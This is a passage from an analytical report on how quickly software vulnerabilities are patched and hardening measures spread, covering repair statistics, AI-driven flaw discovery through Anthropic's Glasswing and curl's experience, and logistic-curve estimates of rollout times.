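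### Flaws inside other products

Administrators could test a server for Heartbleed from outside, but Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record events, was harder to find. In December 2021 its developers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker run code on a server by getting it to record a specially written piece of text. A huge number of commercial and in-house programs contained copies of Log4j. Updating the operating system didn't replace those copies, and many organisations had no list of the programs that contained them. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, investigated the flaw and warned in 2022 that vulnerable copies might remain in use for a decade or longer.

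React2Shell, a flaw in software for building websites, shows how little time a server's owner may have to patch. The software's developers disclosed the flaw on 3 December 2025. A working attack program was public the next day, and on 5 December the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added React2Shell to its list of flaws under attack, according to Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025). Cyber Security News' *Over 644,000 Domains Exposed to Critical React Server Components Vulnerability* reported that on 8 December the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for insecure machines, still found vulnerable code at more than 165,000 addresses. CISA moved the deadline for federal agencies to patch from late December to 12 December, and by that date attackers had broken into more than 50 organisations, according to ThaiCERT's *React2Shell vulnerability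 crisis escalates* (2025).

### Repair times in 2025

The broadest recent figures come from Verizon's annual breach report and cover the flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. The report covers more than 13,000 organisations, and the 2026 edition uses data from November 2024 to October 2025. Organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the catalogue's flaws on their systems, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

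Verizon attributes the decline to the larger number of flaws. CISO Platform reports that the median organisation had 16 flaws from the catalogue to patch, up from 11. The data predate the 2026 surge in AI-discovered flaws, so that surge can't explain the decline.

Qualys, a security firm that contributed more than a billion repair records to Verizon's report, counts each flaw on each machine as a separate instance. Using totals from *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), we can calculate how many instances organisations closed within 28 days of the flaw being added to the catalogue.

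| Year | Instances | Closed within 28 days | Still open after 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.7 million | 38 million | 45% |
| 2024 | 295.8 million | 216 million | 27% |
| 2025 | 527.3 million | 343 million | 35% |

In 2025, organisations had no near-term prospect of closing about 9 per cent of instances, or 47 million. As with Heartbleed, the number still open falls quickly at first and then levels off well above zero.

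These figures are compatible with Verizon's 26 per cent, though they look much better, because Verizon counts a flaw as fully fixed only when an organisation has repaired every affected machine. If a flaw affects 14 machines and each independently has a 91 per cent chance of repair, the organisation will repair all 14 only about 27 per cent of the time. This difference in counting probably also explains why Qualys reports a median of 9 days from detection to closure while Verizon reports 43. An attacker may need only one unpatched machine to get in, so the stricter count is often more relevant.

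Verizon suggests that the data may show a "speed of light" for repair, a limit on what any process with human triage and approval can achieve. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair, which Qualys sells, can close the gap. The table doesn't support a fixed limit very well. The share still open after 28 days fell by 18 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, and organisations closed about 60 per cent more instances in 2025 than in 2024. They were repairing instances faster than ever, but the number needing repair grew even faster.

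Some problems take even longer to fix because no vendor can supply an update for them. Verizon found that suppliers and other third parties took almost eight months to fix half of their weak passwords and badly set permissions. People have to fix these by hand, as they did when replacing certificates after Heartbleed.

### Software that updates itself

A browser's maker controls almost every step from the report of a flaw to the installation of the fix. It writes and tests the fix, then sends it to users' computers in the background, so users only have to restart the browser. Chrome's new warning about unencrypted sites reached all its users this way within about a month.

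Servers can update themselves too, as many lookup servers did when they picked up the new DNSSEC root key. How quickly a fix arrives seems to depend more on whether a person has to act than on whether the machine is a laptop or a server.

Phones have had a mixed record, because an Android update may have to pass through the phone's maker and sometimes the mobile operator. Heartbleed affected Android 4.1.1, and Google estimated in 2014 that 33.5 per cent of Android devices ran some version of 4.1. Durumeric and colleagues couldn't tell how many of those ran 4.1.1.

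Automatic updates can't help once the maker stops producing them. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, and many older PCs don't meet the hardware requirements for Windows 11. Their owners have to buy a new computer, arrange extended support or go without fixes.

The problem is worse for routers, firewalls and other devices at the edge of an organisation's network, because anyone on the internet can reach them. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a joint fact sheet with the FBI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that state-backed attackers use unsupported devices to get into the newer systems behind them. It recommends automatic updates, or replacement where those aren't available. Even US federal agencies, which CISA has ordered to replace such devices, have 12 to 18 months to do so, according to Paganini's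 *CISA pushes Federal agencies to retire end-of-support edge devices* (2026).

### How soon attackers use a flaw

A slow fix does little harm if attackers take even longer to exploit the flaw. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) examined the 495 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck added to its catalogue of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. For 23.43 per cent of the flaws, down from 28.93 per cent in 2025, attacks had started by the day of publication, so faster patching could not have protected the first victims.

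Both figures cover only flaws that attackers are known to have used. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that half of all flaws are exploited within 80 days, which is wrong by a wide margin. The 495 newly exploited flaws in those six months equalled only 1.4 per cent of the number published, which implies about 35,000 published flaws. If half of the 495 were exploited within 80 days, that is about 250 flaws, or 0.7 per cent of those published. This percentage is approximate, since some of the 495 dated from earlier years.

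It is also hard to say how much attackers have sped up. About 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 came under attack within 31 days, almost the same number as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025, so the shorter median doesn't reflect a rush of attacks in the first month. According to *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026), the share of flaws attacked by publication day rose from 23.6 per cent in 2024 before falling again, so the latest figure is a return to an earlier level.

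Other counts give very different times because they start from different sets of flaws. Rapid7 (2026) found a median of 5.0 days from a flaw's publication to its addition to CISA's catalogue, down from 8.5. CISA's catalogue is far more selective than VulnCheck's, and CISA had listed only 12 of the 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use against its decoy machines.

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) includes earlier results on 3,164 vulnerabilities with public attack code. The median time until someone published the code was 2 days, but the mean was 91 because a few cases were very slow. These figures measure when attack code was published, not when the first real attack happened, which researchers often don't know.

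Most of the flaws in Verizon's data were never fully fixed, so its 43 days for repair presumably covers only those that were. Comparing that figure with VulnCheck's 80 days for attacks therefore doesn't show that defenders usually win. CISA also adds a flaw to its catalogue only once attacks are under way, so the 35 per cent of instances still open 28 days after listing had been exposed to a known attack for at least four weeks. Organisations had patched only 12.1 per cent of instances before CISA listed the flaw.

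Disclosing a flaw attracts attackers. A study of 18 flaws that attackers had secretly exploited, also in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, found that attacks rose by up to 100,000 times after the flaws became public. In the traffic Durumeric and colleagues recorded, the first attempts to exploit Heartbleed came about 21 hours after its disclosure. Maintainers try to reduce the risk by telling distributors privately before disclosing a flaw to the public, but OpenSSL gave some distributors less than a day's notice of Heartbleed and others, including Ubuntu, none. Private warnings may also be getting less effective. Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working attack, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

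### Three days for the worst flaws

In June 2026 CISA replaced its patching rules for US federal agencies with a system based on risk. Agencies now consider whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them (CISA, 2026).

An agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, and must also check whether someone has already broken in, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1 per cent of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day class, while 60 per cent were less dangerous and could wait until the next system upgrade. Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves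 cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its suppliers to adopt matching rules.

The approach makes sense because attackers only ever use a few flaws, so staff can delay most updates and spend more time on the urgent ones. But it requires agencies to know which machines they have and which are exposed, and the Heartbleed survey suggests that even well-informed operators can miss some. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

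## Has AI sped up the finding and fixing of flaws?

AI has made finding flaws much faster. It has also sped up repairs at some companies that use it on their own code. But by November 2026, open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, had fixed only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

Most of the public evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) lists eleven organisations that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. By late May, about 50 organisations had access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source maintainers.

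The programme has two parts. The partners searched their own software and had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects that other people maintain. Press reports sometimes mixed up the two parts' results. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* compared the partners' 10,000 flaws with 97 patches, all for the open-source projects.

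### From a candidate to a patch

A flaw in an open-source project goes through these steps:

1. Claude scans the code and lists candidates, which are crashes or suspected flaws that nobody has checked yet.
2. One of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic sends other candidates directly to maintainers without this check, sometimes at their request.
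3. The maintainers decide whether they agree, and write a fix.
4. They release the fix. Anthropic then counts the flaw as patched, even if few users have installed the new version.
5. Anthropic publishes the details once users have had time to update, or once a deadline has passed.

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted Anthropic's totals for late May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

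| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |

Anthropic reported flaws far faster than earlier automated tools had. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs with huge numbers of generated inputs, logged more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in nine years, or about four a day. Anthropic reported roughly 25 a day in its first nine weeks, while maintainers fixed about 1.5 a day, according to Help Net Security's account of an analysis by the security firm Tuskira. Tuskira treated all the reported flaws as verified, but Anthropic had reported seven in ten of them without an outside check.

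Maintainers have since doubled their pace, patching about 3.2 flaws a day between the two dates in the table. Anthropic reported about 21 a day over the same period, so the number of open reports still grew by about 18 a day. These rates are approximate because Anthropic removed many duplicates from its November total, and some of the reports will turn out not to need a fix.

In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That figure can cover only the flaws that maintainers had already patched. Because the programme was only a few weeks old, those were bound to be the ones patched quickly, so the average for all flaws will be longer.

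Anthropic attributes the delay to a shortage of people who can check flaws, report them, and design and install patches. Its figures suggest two separate shortages. By November the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 candidates, or 17 per cent, and confirmed about 6,000 as real. Only 1,862 of these had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says many were waiting because it lacked the capacity to report them. It could ease this shortage by paying for more reviewers.

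The shortage of maintainers' time is harder to fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Maintainers seem to have concentrated on the worst flaws. By late May they had patched 75 (14 per cent) of the 530 flaws that Anthropic estimated to be of high or critical severity, but only about 2 per cent of the rest. In August Anthropic set aside another $35 million in credits for open-source security, including patching, according to The Next Web (2026). The credits pay for the use of AI models, which can help a maintainer write a patch, but they don't pay for the time a volunteer spends reviewing it.

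Anthropic is also shortening its disclosure deadlines. Until the end of 2026, maintainers normally have 90 days before it publishes a flaw. From 1 January 2027, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with a possible two-week extension for maintainers who are making progress. Deadlines sped up several of the earlier rollouts, but those deadlines mostly applied to organisations that had staff and something to lose. If an overworked volunteer misses the deadline, attackers may learn about a flaw that has no patch. Anthropic says it will try to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project a large number of reports.

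### Two counts of the same repairs

The count of 217 fixes by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity is much lower than Anthropic's 629, although both are for 2 November. Garrity used Anthropic's public ledger, a list in which each finding has its own entry and status. Poireault gives the breakdown of its 7,349 entries:

- 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419.
- 193 had not yet gone to maintainers.
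- 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed.
- 217 were marked as fixed.

The ledger thus marked 217 of 5,083 reported flaws as fixed, or 4.3 per cent. The dashboard has almost the same number of reported flaws but nearly three times as many patches. The ledger probably lags because Anthropic updates it in occasional batches and keeps most details secret until a flaw's disclosure period is over. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also suggests that 217 is too low. It lists 442 published vulnerabilities that it attributes to Anthropic, and software makers usually publish a vulnerability when they have a fix. The dashboard's 12.4 per cent is therefore the better estimate.

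The percentages in press reports are less reliable. Poireault's article gives the 4,866 reported flaws as "almost 13%" of the 5,276 entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals, but they are 92 per cent. The article also puts the 217 fixes at less than 0.5 per cent of everything Glasswing found, but they are 0.57 per cent of the 37,966 candidates. Maintainers could not have fixed most of those candidates, because Anthropic had never reported them. The article is also wrong that all 5,276 entries had been validated, since most of the reports skipped the outside check.

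Even the dashboard's figure leaves out some repairs, because maintainers often fix a flaw without publishing a notice, and Anthropic then has to use Claude to search for the patch. Many reports were also recent. The ledger listed only about 2,100 flaws as reported in early September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*), so maintainers may have had more than half of the November total for less than two months.

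Anthropic may also get credit for repairs that would have happened anyway. VulnCheck found several cases where a patch seems to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw, and one in OpenSSL where AISLE, an AI security company, had already supplied a fix.

Garrity's harshest criticism is that the ledger gained 4,613 entries between September and November but only 15 fixes. Duplicates rose from 2 to about 1,670 over the same period, which he saw as confirming his warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Flaws that someone else already knew about come under "withdrawn", which rose by only 174. The duplicates are still a problem because Anthropic had already reported many of them, so maintainers may have spent time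 reading about the same flaw twice.

Garrity also notes that attackers have used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities, and doubts that the rest are as dangerous as Anthropic's launch suggested. But we would also expect few attacks if defenders found the flaws first and fixed them, so we can't tell from the low number whether attackers would have found the other 440 useful. VulnCheck sells data on which vulnerabilities attackers exploit, which is more valuable to customers who believe most flaws can wait.

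### Companies that fix their own code

Repairs have been much faster where the organisation that finds a flaw also controls the code. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities while testing Mythos Preview and fixed them all in one release, Firefox 150. By comparison, open-source projects had made 680 repairs by November.

Elektroniktidningen's *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl* describes 180 of the Firefox flaws as severe, 80 as moderate and 11 as minor. It also reports that Mozilla fixed 423 vulnerabilities across all versions of Firefox in April 2026, compared with a record of 31 the year before. If that record is also for a single month, the April total was almost fourteen times as high. These totals don't show how long each repair took, but Mozilla's developers clearly kept up with a sudden increase in findings. They know the code, are paid to maintain it, and can send users an update without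 anyone else's permission.

Anthropic's Claude Security scans a customer's code and can suggest fixes. In the first three weeks after its release, people used one of Anthropic's models with it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching largely because companies were fixing their own code. The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not say how many flaws the tool had found or how serious they were. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026), but an "issue" could be anything from a missing update to a serious flaw.

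Much of this evidence is about how many flaws get fixed rather than how long each fix takes, and one can change without the other. In Mosk's study, firms with early access to Mythos disclosed more flaws but fixed each one no faster. A company can fix more flaws by having more people and AI systems work at once, but its customers may still wait just as long for any particular fix.

### What curl's maintainer received

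Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a data-transfer tool with more than 20 billion copies in use. His published opinion of several rounds of AI-generated reports is more mixed than Anthropic's or VulnCheck's.

Stenberg received the first Mythos report in May 2026. The model had analysed 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026), curl's security team accepted only one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described limits that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg was happier with about 20 further bugs in the report, which contained few false alarms.

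Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. But he thinks modern AI tools are much better than traditional code analysers, and that projects which don't use them are leaving flaws for attackers to find. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Mythos may have found little because the easier flaws were gone. Stenberg said he didn't know enough to explain why it had found so many more in Firefox, which is a much larger program.

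By late August, neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more in curl. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, explains that AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports, six of which became published vulnerabilities. Fort works for AISLE and had good reason to publicise the result. Even so, when one tool stops finding flaws, defenders can't assume that an attacker with a different tool will find none either.

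In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that examines open-source projects at their maintainers' request. The service sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes, according to Gooding (2026) in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*. Anthropic said at the launch that it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The service avoids that bottleneck by leaving validation to the maintainers.

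The curl team signed up, and on 5 November it received an email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities. Claude had rated one as medium severity and the rest as low, and had also found 23 ordinary bugs (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). By 9 November the team had published 34 of the 45 reports. Of these, it had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and was undecided on nine. It had judged that the other 19, about three-quarters of those it had decided on, were not vulnerabilities.

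VulnCheck uses this result to question Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of reviewed findings are real, but the two figures measure different things. The outside firms judge whether a bug exists, and Anthropic counts it as real even if the maintainers see no need to fix it. Stenberg's team judges whether the bug is a security problem in curl. The curl reports had also skipped the outside check. Because curl is one of the most thoroughly examined programs, a less-tested project would probably get a higher share of useful reports. Maintainers still have to spend time on every report, including the ones they reject.

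Stenberg didn't blame Anthropic for sending so many at once, because his team had asked for them. He thought that if Anthropic hadn't sent them, other people with capable AI tools would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately.

### Can AI write the patch?

Many of the reports to curl came with a suggested patch and a way to reproduce the flaw. An AI system can test its own patch by rerunning the attack to check that it now fails, then running the project's existing tests. Passing both checks is useful evidence that the patch works, but it doesn't prove that the repair is complete.

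Suppose an image viewer reads the width stated in a file and copies that many pixels into a buffer with room for 4,000. An attacker's file states a width of 20,000. A patch that rejects widths above 10,000 blocks that file and passes every test that uses normal images, but a file with a width of 5,000 still overflows the buffer. A maintainer who knows the buffer's size would notice this, which is one reason review takes time.

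The most controlled test so far was DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. In the final in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. The systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't known about, and produced patches for 11. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, so writing a plausible patch can be quick, at least for the kinds of flaw the organisers chose. But the organisers scored the patches mainly with automated tests, and a maintainer may reject a passing patch that is hard to understand or conflicts with other plans for the code.

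Maintainers of real open-source projects have judged patches from Google DeepMind's CodeMender. It uses an AI model and conventional tools that analyse and test the code, and a second model checks for unintended changes in how the program behaves. Researchers review each patch before sending it to the project. In October 2025, Google said CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. That total includes only accepted patches, so we can't calculate an acceptance rate from it.

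OpenAI launched a similar security tool, Aardvark, in late 2025, and Amazon and Microsoft have AI agents that find and repair flaws internally, according to TechInformed. Outsiders can't easily evaluate internal repairs because they don't see the rejected patches or the ones that later caused problems.

Maintainers' opinions of AI-written patches vary. Stenberg says they are often incomplete and need a developer to check and adjust them. Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation and was promoting Glasswing at the time, says Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, was sceptical at first but later called some of the patches "pretty good". Both opinions are consistent with AI saving skilled developers some work without replacing their judgement. AI translation of whole programs into Rust has a similar limit, because checking the result takes longer than producing it.

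Anthropic's dashboard doesn't separate patches written by AI from those written by maintainers, so the 629 repairs don't show how much AI has helped. In July 2026, CSIS concluded that AI can speed up some kinds of repair, but the strongest results still came from controlled or pilot settings.

### More patches than users can safely install

The jump to more than 100,000 published vulnerabilities in 2026 is also straining the organisations that use the software. Anthropic's open-source work accounts for very little of that increase, since VulnCheck attributes only about 0.5 per cent of the year's published vulnerabilities to the company. Glasswing partners will have found some of the others in their own products, and many people now search for flaws with other AI tools. There is no reliable count of how many of the year's published vulnerabilities were found by AI.

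In July Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its regular monthly release, according to a report in The Register that Hendrix and Faler cite. An ordinary Windows user has fewer updates than that to install, because a single update can contain many fixes. A large company has more work, because it may run dozens of Microsoft products alongside its own software and has to test whether they still work together after each update.

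Hendrix and Faler note, citing CNBC, that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos had found. Even a large bank needed that many people, so AI has evidently not automated the work of installing patches. Few organisations could afford to hire so many, and a hospital or a town council with a small IT department is likely to fall further behind.

Rushed patching can cause outages, because organisations that shorten their testing miss more faulty updates. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Hendrix and Faler cite press reports suggesting that rushed patching was to blame. That is plausible, but large organisations have outages in ordinary times too, so several in one week don't prove a common cause. To confirm the explanation, each organisation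 would have to trace its outage to a particular patch.

If hurried patches did cause the outages, defenders have to weigh the risk of giving attackers another month to exploit a flaw against the risk that an untested fix will itself shut down a service. An IT manager whose last urgent update caused an outage may also take longer to install the next one.

The number of AI-prompted reports and patches may not keep growing. Hendrix and Faler cite a report from 9 November that Linus Torvalds, who created and still leads Linux, saw signs that AI-prompted patches had peaked. Five days later Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, warned that a "vulnerability tsunami" was only months away and that there would not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure. Torvalds was judging from the patches that reach Linux, whose developers have dealt with AI reports for longer than most. Clinton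 can see what unreleased models can find, but he works for a company that sells AI models. Reports to a project could fall as its easier flaws run out, then rise again when a better tool appears, as happened with curl, which received 29 reports from AISLE the day after Stenberg had said that Mythos and Codex Security could find nothing more.

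## How long would hardening take at these rates?

A hardening measure would take about six years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the systems that need it if it spread as HTTPS did, and about twenty if it spread as IPv6 has. To shorten either time substantially, AI would have to speed up testing and replacement, because the engineering it has sped up so far is a small part of most long rollouts.

### Fitting the curve

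Two points on a logistic curve are enough to calculate its steepness, k. If the share of adopters was s1 at time t1 and s2 at time t2, then

k = [ln(s2/(1 - s2)) - ln(s1/(1 - s1))] / (t2 - t1)

and the 10-90 time is 4.39/k.

For HTTPS, Thompson and colleagues give a range of shares for each date. Values near the middle are 40 per cent of Chrome page loads in 2015 and 97 per cent in 2020:

- ln(0.40/0.60) = -0.405
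- ln(0.97/0.03) = 3.476
- k = (3.476 + 0.405)/5 = 0.776 a year
- 10-90 time = 4.39/0.776 = 5.7 years

Using the ends of the ranges instead gives between 4.0 years (30 to 99 per cent) and 7.0 years (45 to 95 per cent).

The curve fits the rollout only roughly. It reaches 50 per cent in mid-2015, more than a year before Google reported that the share of desktop page loads had passed half. It also predicts 99.9 per cent by 2025, when the actual share on Windows was 95 per cent.

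For IPv6, Google's figure crossed 1 per cent on 27 October 2012, according to the Internet Society's *IPv6 Deployment Hits 2%, Keeps Growing* (2013). The Internet Society (2026), a non-profit that promotes the internet's development, reports that it reached 50.1 per cent on 28 March 2026, 13.4 years later:

- ln(0.01/0.99) = -4.595
- ln(0.501/0.499) = 0.004
- k = (0.004 + 4.595)/13.4 = 0.343 a year
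- 10-90 time = 4.39/0.343 = 12.8 years

This result depends heavily on the choice of dates. Google's figure was 12 per cent in June 2016, according to CircleID's *Google's IPv6 Stats Hit 12% on Fourth Anniversary of World IPv6 Launch* (2016). It was 46.33 per cent a year before the 2026 milestone, according to Shopifreaks' *Google data shows IPv6 carried 50.1% of internet traffic* (2026), but had already touched 49.56 per cent on one day in June 2025. Each pair of dates gives a different answer:

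| Period | Share of Google's users on IPv6 | k per year | 10-90 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2012 to September 2013 | 1% to 2% | 0.77 | 5.7 years |
| October 2012 to June 2016 | 1% to 12% | 0.72 | 6.1 years |
| October 2012 to March 2026 | 1% to 50.1% | 0.34 | 13 years |
| June 2016 to March 2026 | 12% to 50.1% | 0.20 | 22 years |
| March 2025 to March 2026 | 46.3% to 50.1% | 0.15 | 29 years |
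| June 2025 to March 2026 | 49.6% to 50.1% | 0.03 | 156 years |

The last row mostly reflects day-to-day variation, which is much larger than the gain itself. The first row is more worrying for a forecaster. In 2013 IPv6 seemed to be spreading as fast as HTTPS did a few years later. The Internet Society's *One Year after World IPv6 Launch, Number of IPv6-Connected Internet Users Doubles* (2013) noted that use had doubled three years running and that, if the trend continued, more than half of internet users would have IPv6 in less than six years. On Google's measure, reaching half took almost thirteen years.

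The answer changes so much partly because the formula uses the ratio of adopters to non-adopters. Going from 1 to 2 per cent counts as much as going from 50 to 67 per cent, since both roughly double that ratio. More than half of the rise in the 13-year fit therefore comes from the first four years, when few people had IPv6.

The other reason is that k fell. The 13-year curve gives a share of about 3 per cent in June 2016, when the actual share was 12 per cent, so no single logistic curve fits the whole record. Early growth came from networks that found IPv6 cheap to adopt or urgently needed addresses, and many of the other networks had IPv4 equipment that still worked.

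A straight line fits recent years better. SIDN's *IPv6 capability now past 50 per cent in APAC region as well* put the gain at a little under 5 percentage points a year in 2025, and a reader of APNIC's article on the 50 per cent milestone calculated a gain of about 10 points every three years since 2018. At those rates, IPv6 would reach 90 per cent between 2034 and 2038. Going from 10 to 50 per cent took about ten years, so going from 10 to 90 per cent would take 18 to 22 years.

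For comparison, *The Internet as Quantitative Social Science Platform* (2017) estimates that the internet took 16.1 years on average to go from 1 to 99 per cent of its final level within a country, and cites about 60 years for electrification and 100 for steam power. Assuming logistic growth, these larger changes took about 8, 29 and 48 years respectively to go from 10 to 90 per cent.

### Why DNSSEC gives no estimate

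All these calculations assume that adoption eventually reaches 100 per cent. If it stops at a lower ceiling L, the formula has to use ln(s/(L - s)) instead. With 7 per cent of domain names signed, DNSSEC is near the start of its adoption curve if the ceiling is 100 per cent, but past the midpoint if the ceiling is 10 per cent.

Early data can't settle which ceiling is right. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that the start of an S-shaped curve contains a lot of information about its growth rate and very little about where it will level off. Its example curves match exactly until they near the lowest ceiling, even though the highest ceiling is ten times as high.

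This problem has spoiled real forecasts. A July 2020 paper fitted a logistic curve to COVID-19 cases and predicted a final total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, there had been at least ten times as many. They also point out that early adopters of a technology may behave differently from later ones, so a curve fitted to early adoption is weak evidence about later adoption.

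A curve fitted to the growth of signed .com names between 2020 and 2023 would give a 10-90 time of roughly ten years, but that estimate would be no more trustworthy than the 2013 forecast for IPv6. A few companies' defaults may explain much of the growth, and most owners have shown no sign of following. More data from the same years wouldn't help much. John D. Cook's *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) finds that points from only the left half of the curve can give very wide errors or no fit, and that a few points spread along the curve are better than many at one end.

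### What happens when AI speeds up one step

A fitted curve can't tell us what would happen if AI made part of the work faster. For that, we can divide a rollout into steps. If each step starts when the previous one ends, the total time is

T = t1/s1 + t2/s2 + t3/s3 + ...

where t is the normal length of a step and s is how many times faster AI makes it.

Suppose a new protection needs one year of engineering, two years of testing and release, and five years for owners to replace or update their systems. These durations are invented, but the last step was also the longest in the earlier cases.

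| What changes | Engineering | Testing and release | Replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 years |
| Engineering 20 times faster | 0.05 | 2 | 5 | 7.05 years |
| Testing twice as fast | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 years |
| Replacement twice as fast | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 5.5 years |
| Engineering 20 times, testing 4 times, replacement twice as fast | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.05 years |
| Engineering 20 times faster, testing half as fast | 0.05 | 4 | 5 | 9.05 years |

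Making engineering 20 times faster would save less time than making testing twice as fast, and even instant engineering would leave seven years of work. Doubling the speed of replacement would save two and a half years, which is half a year more than eliminating all the engineering and half the testing.

The last row is a real possibility, because AI can produce so many fixes that the people who test them fall behind and hardening takes longer than it would have without AI. Repair times had already lengthened in 2025 as the number of flaws grew.

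In practice, steps often overlap. An organisation can start replacing some systems while engineers are still working on others. If the steps overlapped completely, the rollout would take as long as its slowest step, which is five years in the example, and faster engineering would not shorten it.

AI can probably speed up testing somewhat. It already writes tests for small libraries cheaply, and a company can run many tests at once. But some checks have to wait for real events. A hospital that changes its billing software may want to watch it run through the end of a month before trusting it.

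Replacement is the hardest step to speed up, because someone may have to buy a machine, visit the site or shut down a production line. AI might help more by letting people avoid this step than by speeding it up. *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, Schneier on Security, 2026) recommends putting fridges, thermostats and industrial controllers that nobody can patch behind a restrictive, constantly updated firewall. If installing the firewall took one year instead of the five needed to replace the devices, the total in the second row would fall from 7.05 to 3.05 years. The devices would still be vulnerable to an attacker who got past the firewall.

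### Could hardening go faster than the record suggests?

Past adopters often had little reason to hurry. In 2015 the owner of a small website could leave it on HTTP for years without noticing any harm. An organisation that expects AI-assisted attacks within weeks has a much stronger motive, and strong motives have produced faster rollouts. In the fastest year of the Y2K repair, US federal agencies moved at a pace that corresponds to a 10-90 time of about 1.5 years. The pace of China's route signing in 2026 corresponds to about three months.

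However, a greater threat doesn't give an organisation the staff to respond. In 2025, most organisations left many flaws unfixed even though attackers were already using them. A greater threat would probably speed up hardening most where the owner can act but has chosen not to.

AI agents might do the work of the missing staff. In principle, an agent could list a town council's machines, find out which programs depend on them, prepare the new configuration and test it. Engineers did all the earlier migrations themselves, so a forecast based only on those migrations would not account for AI labour.

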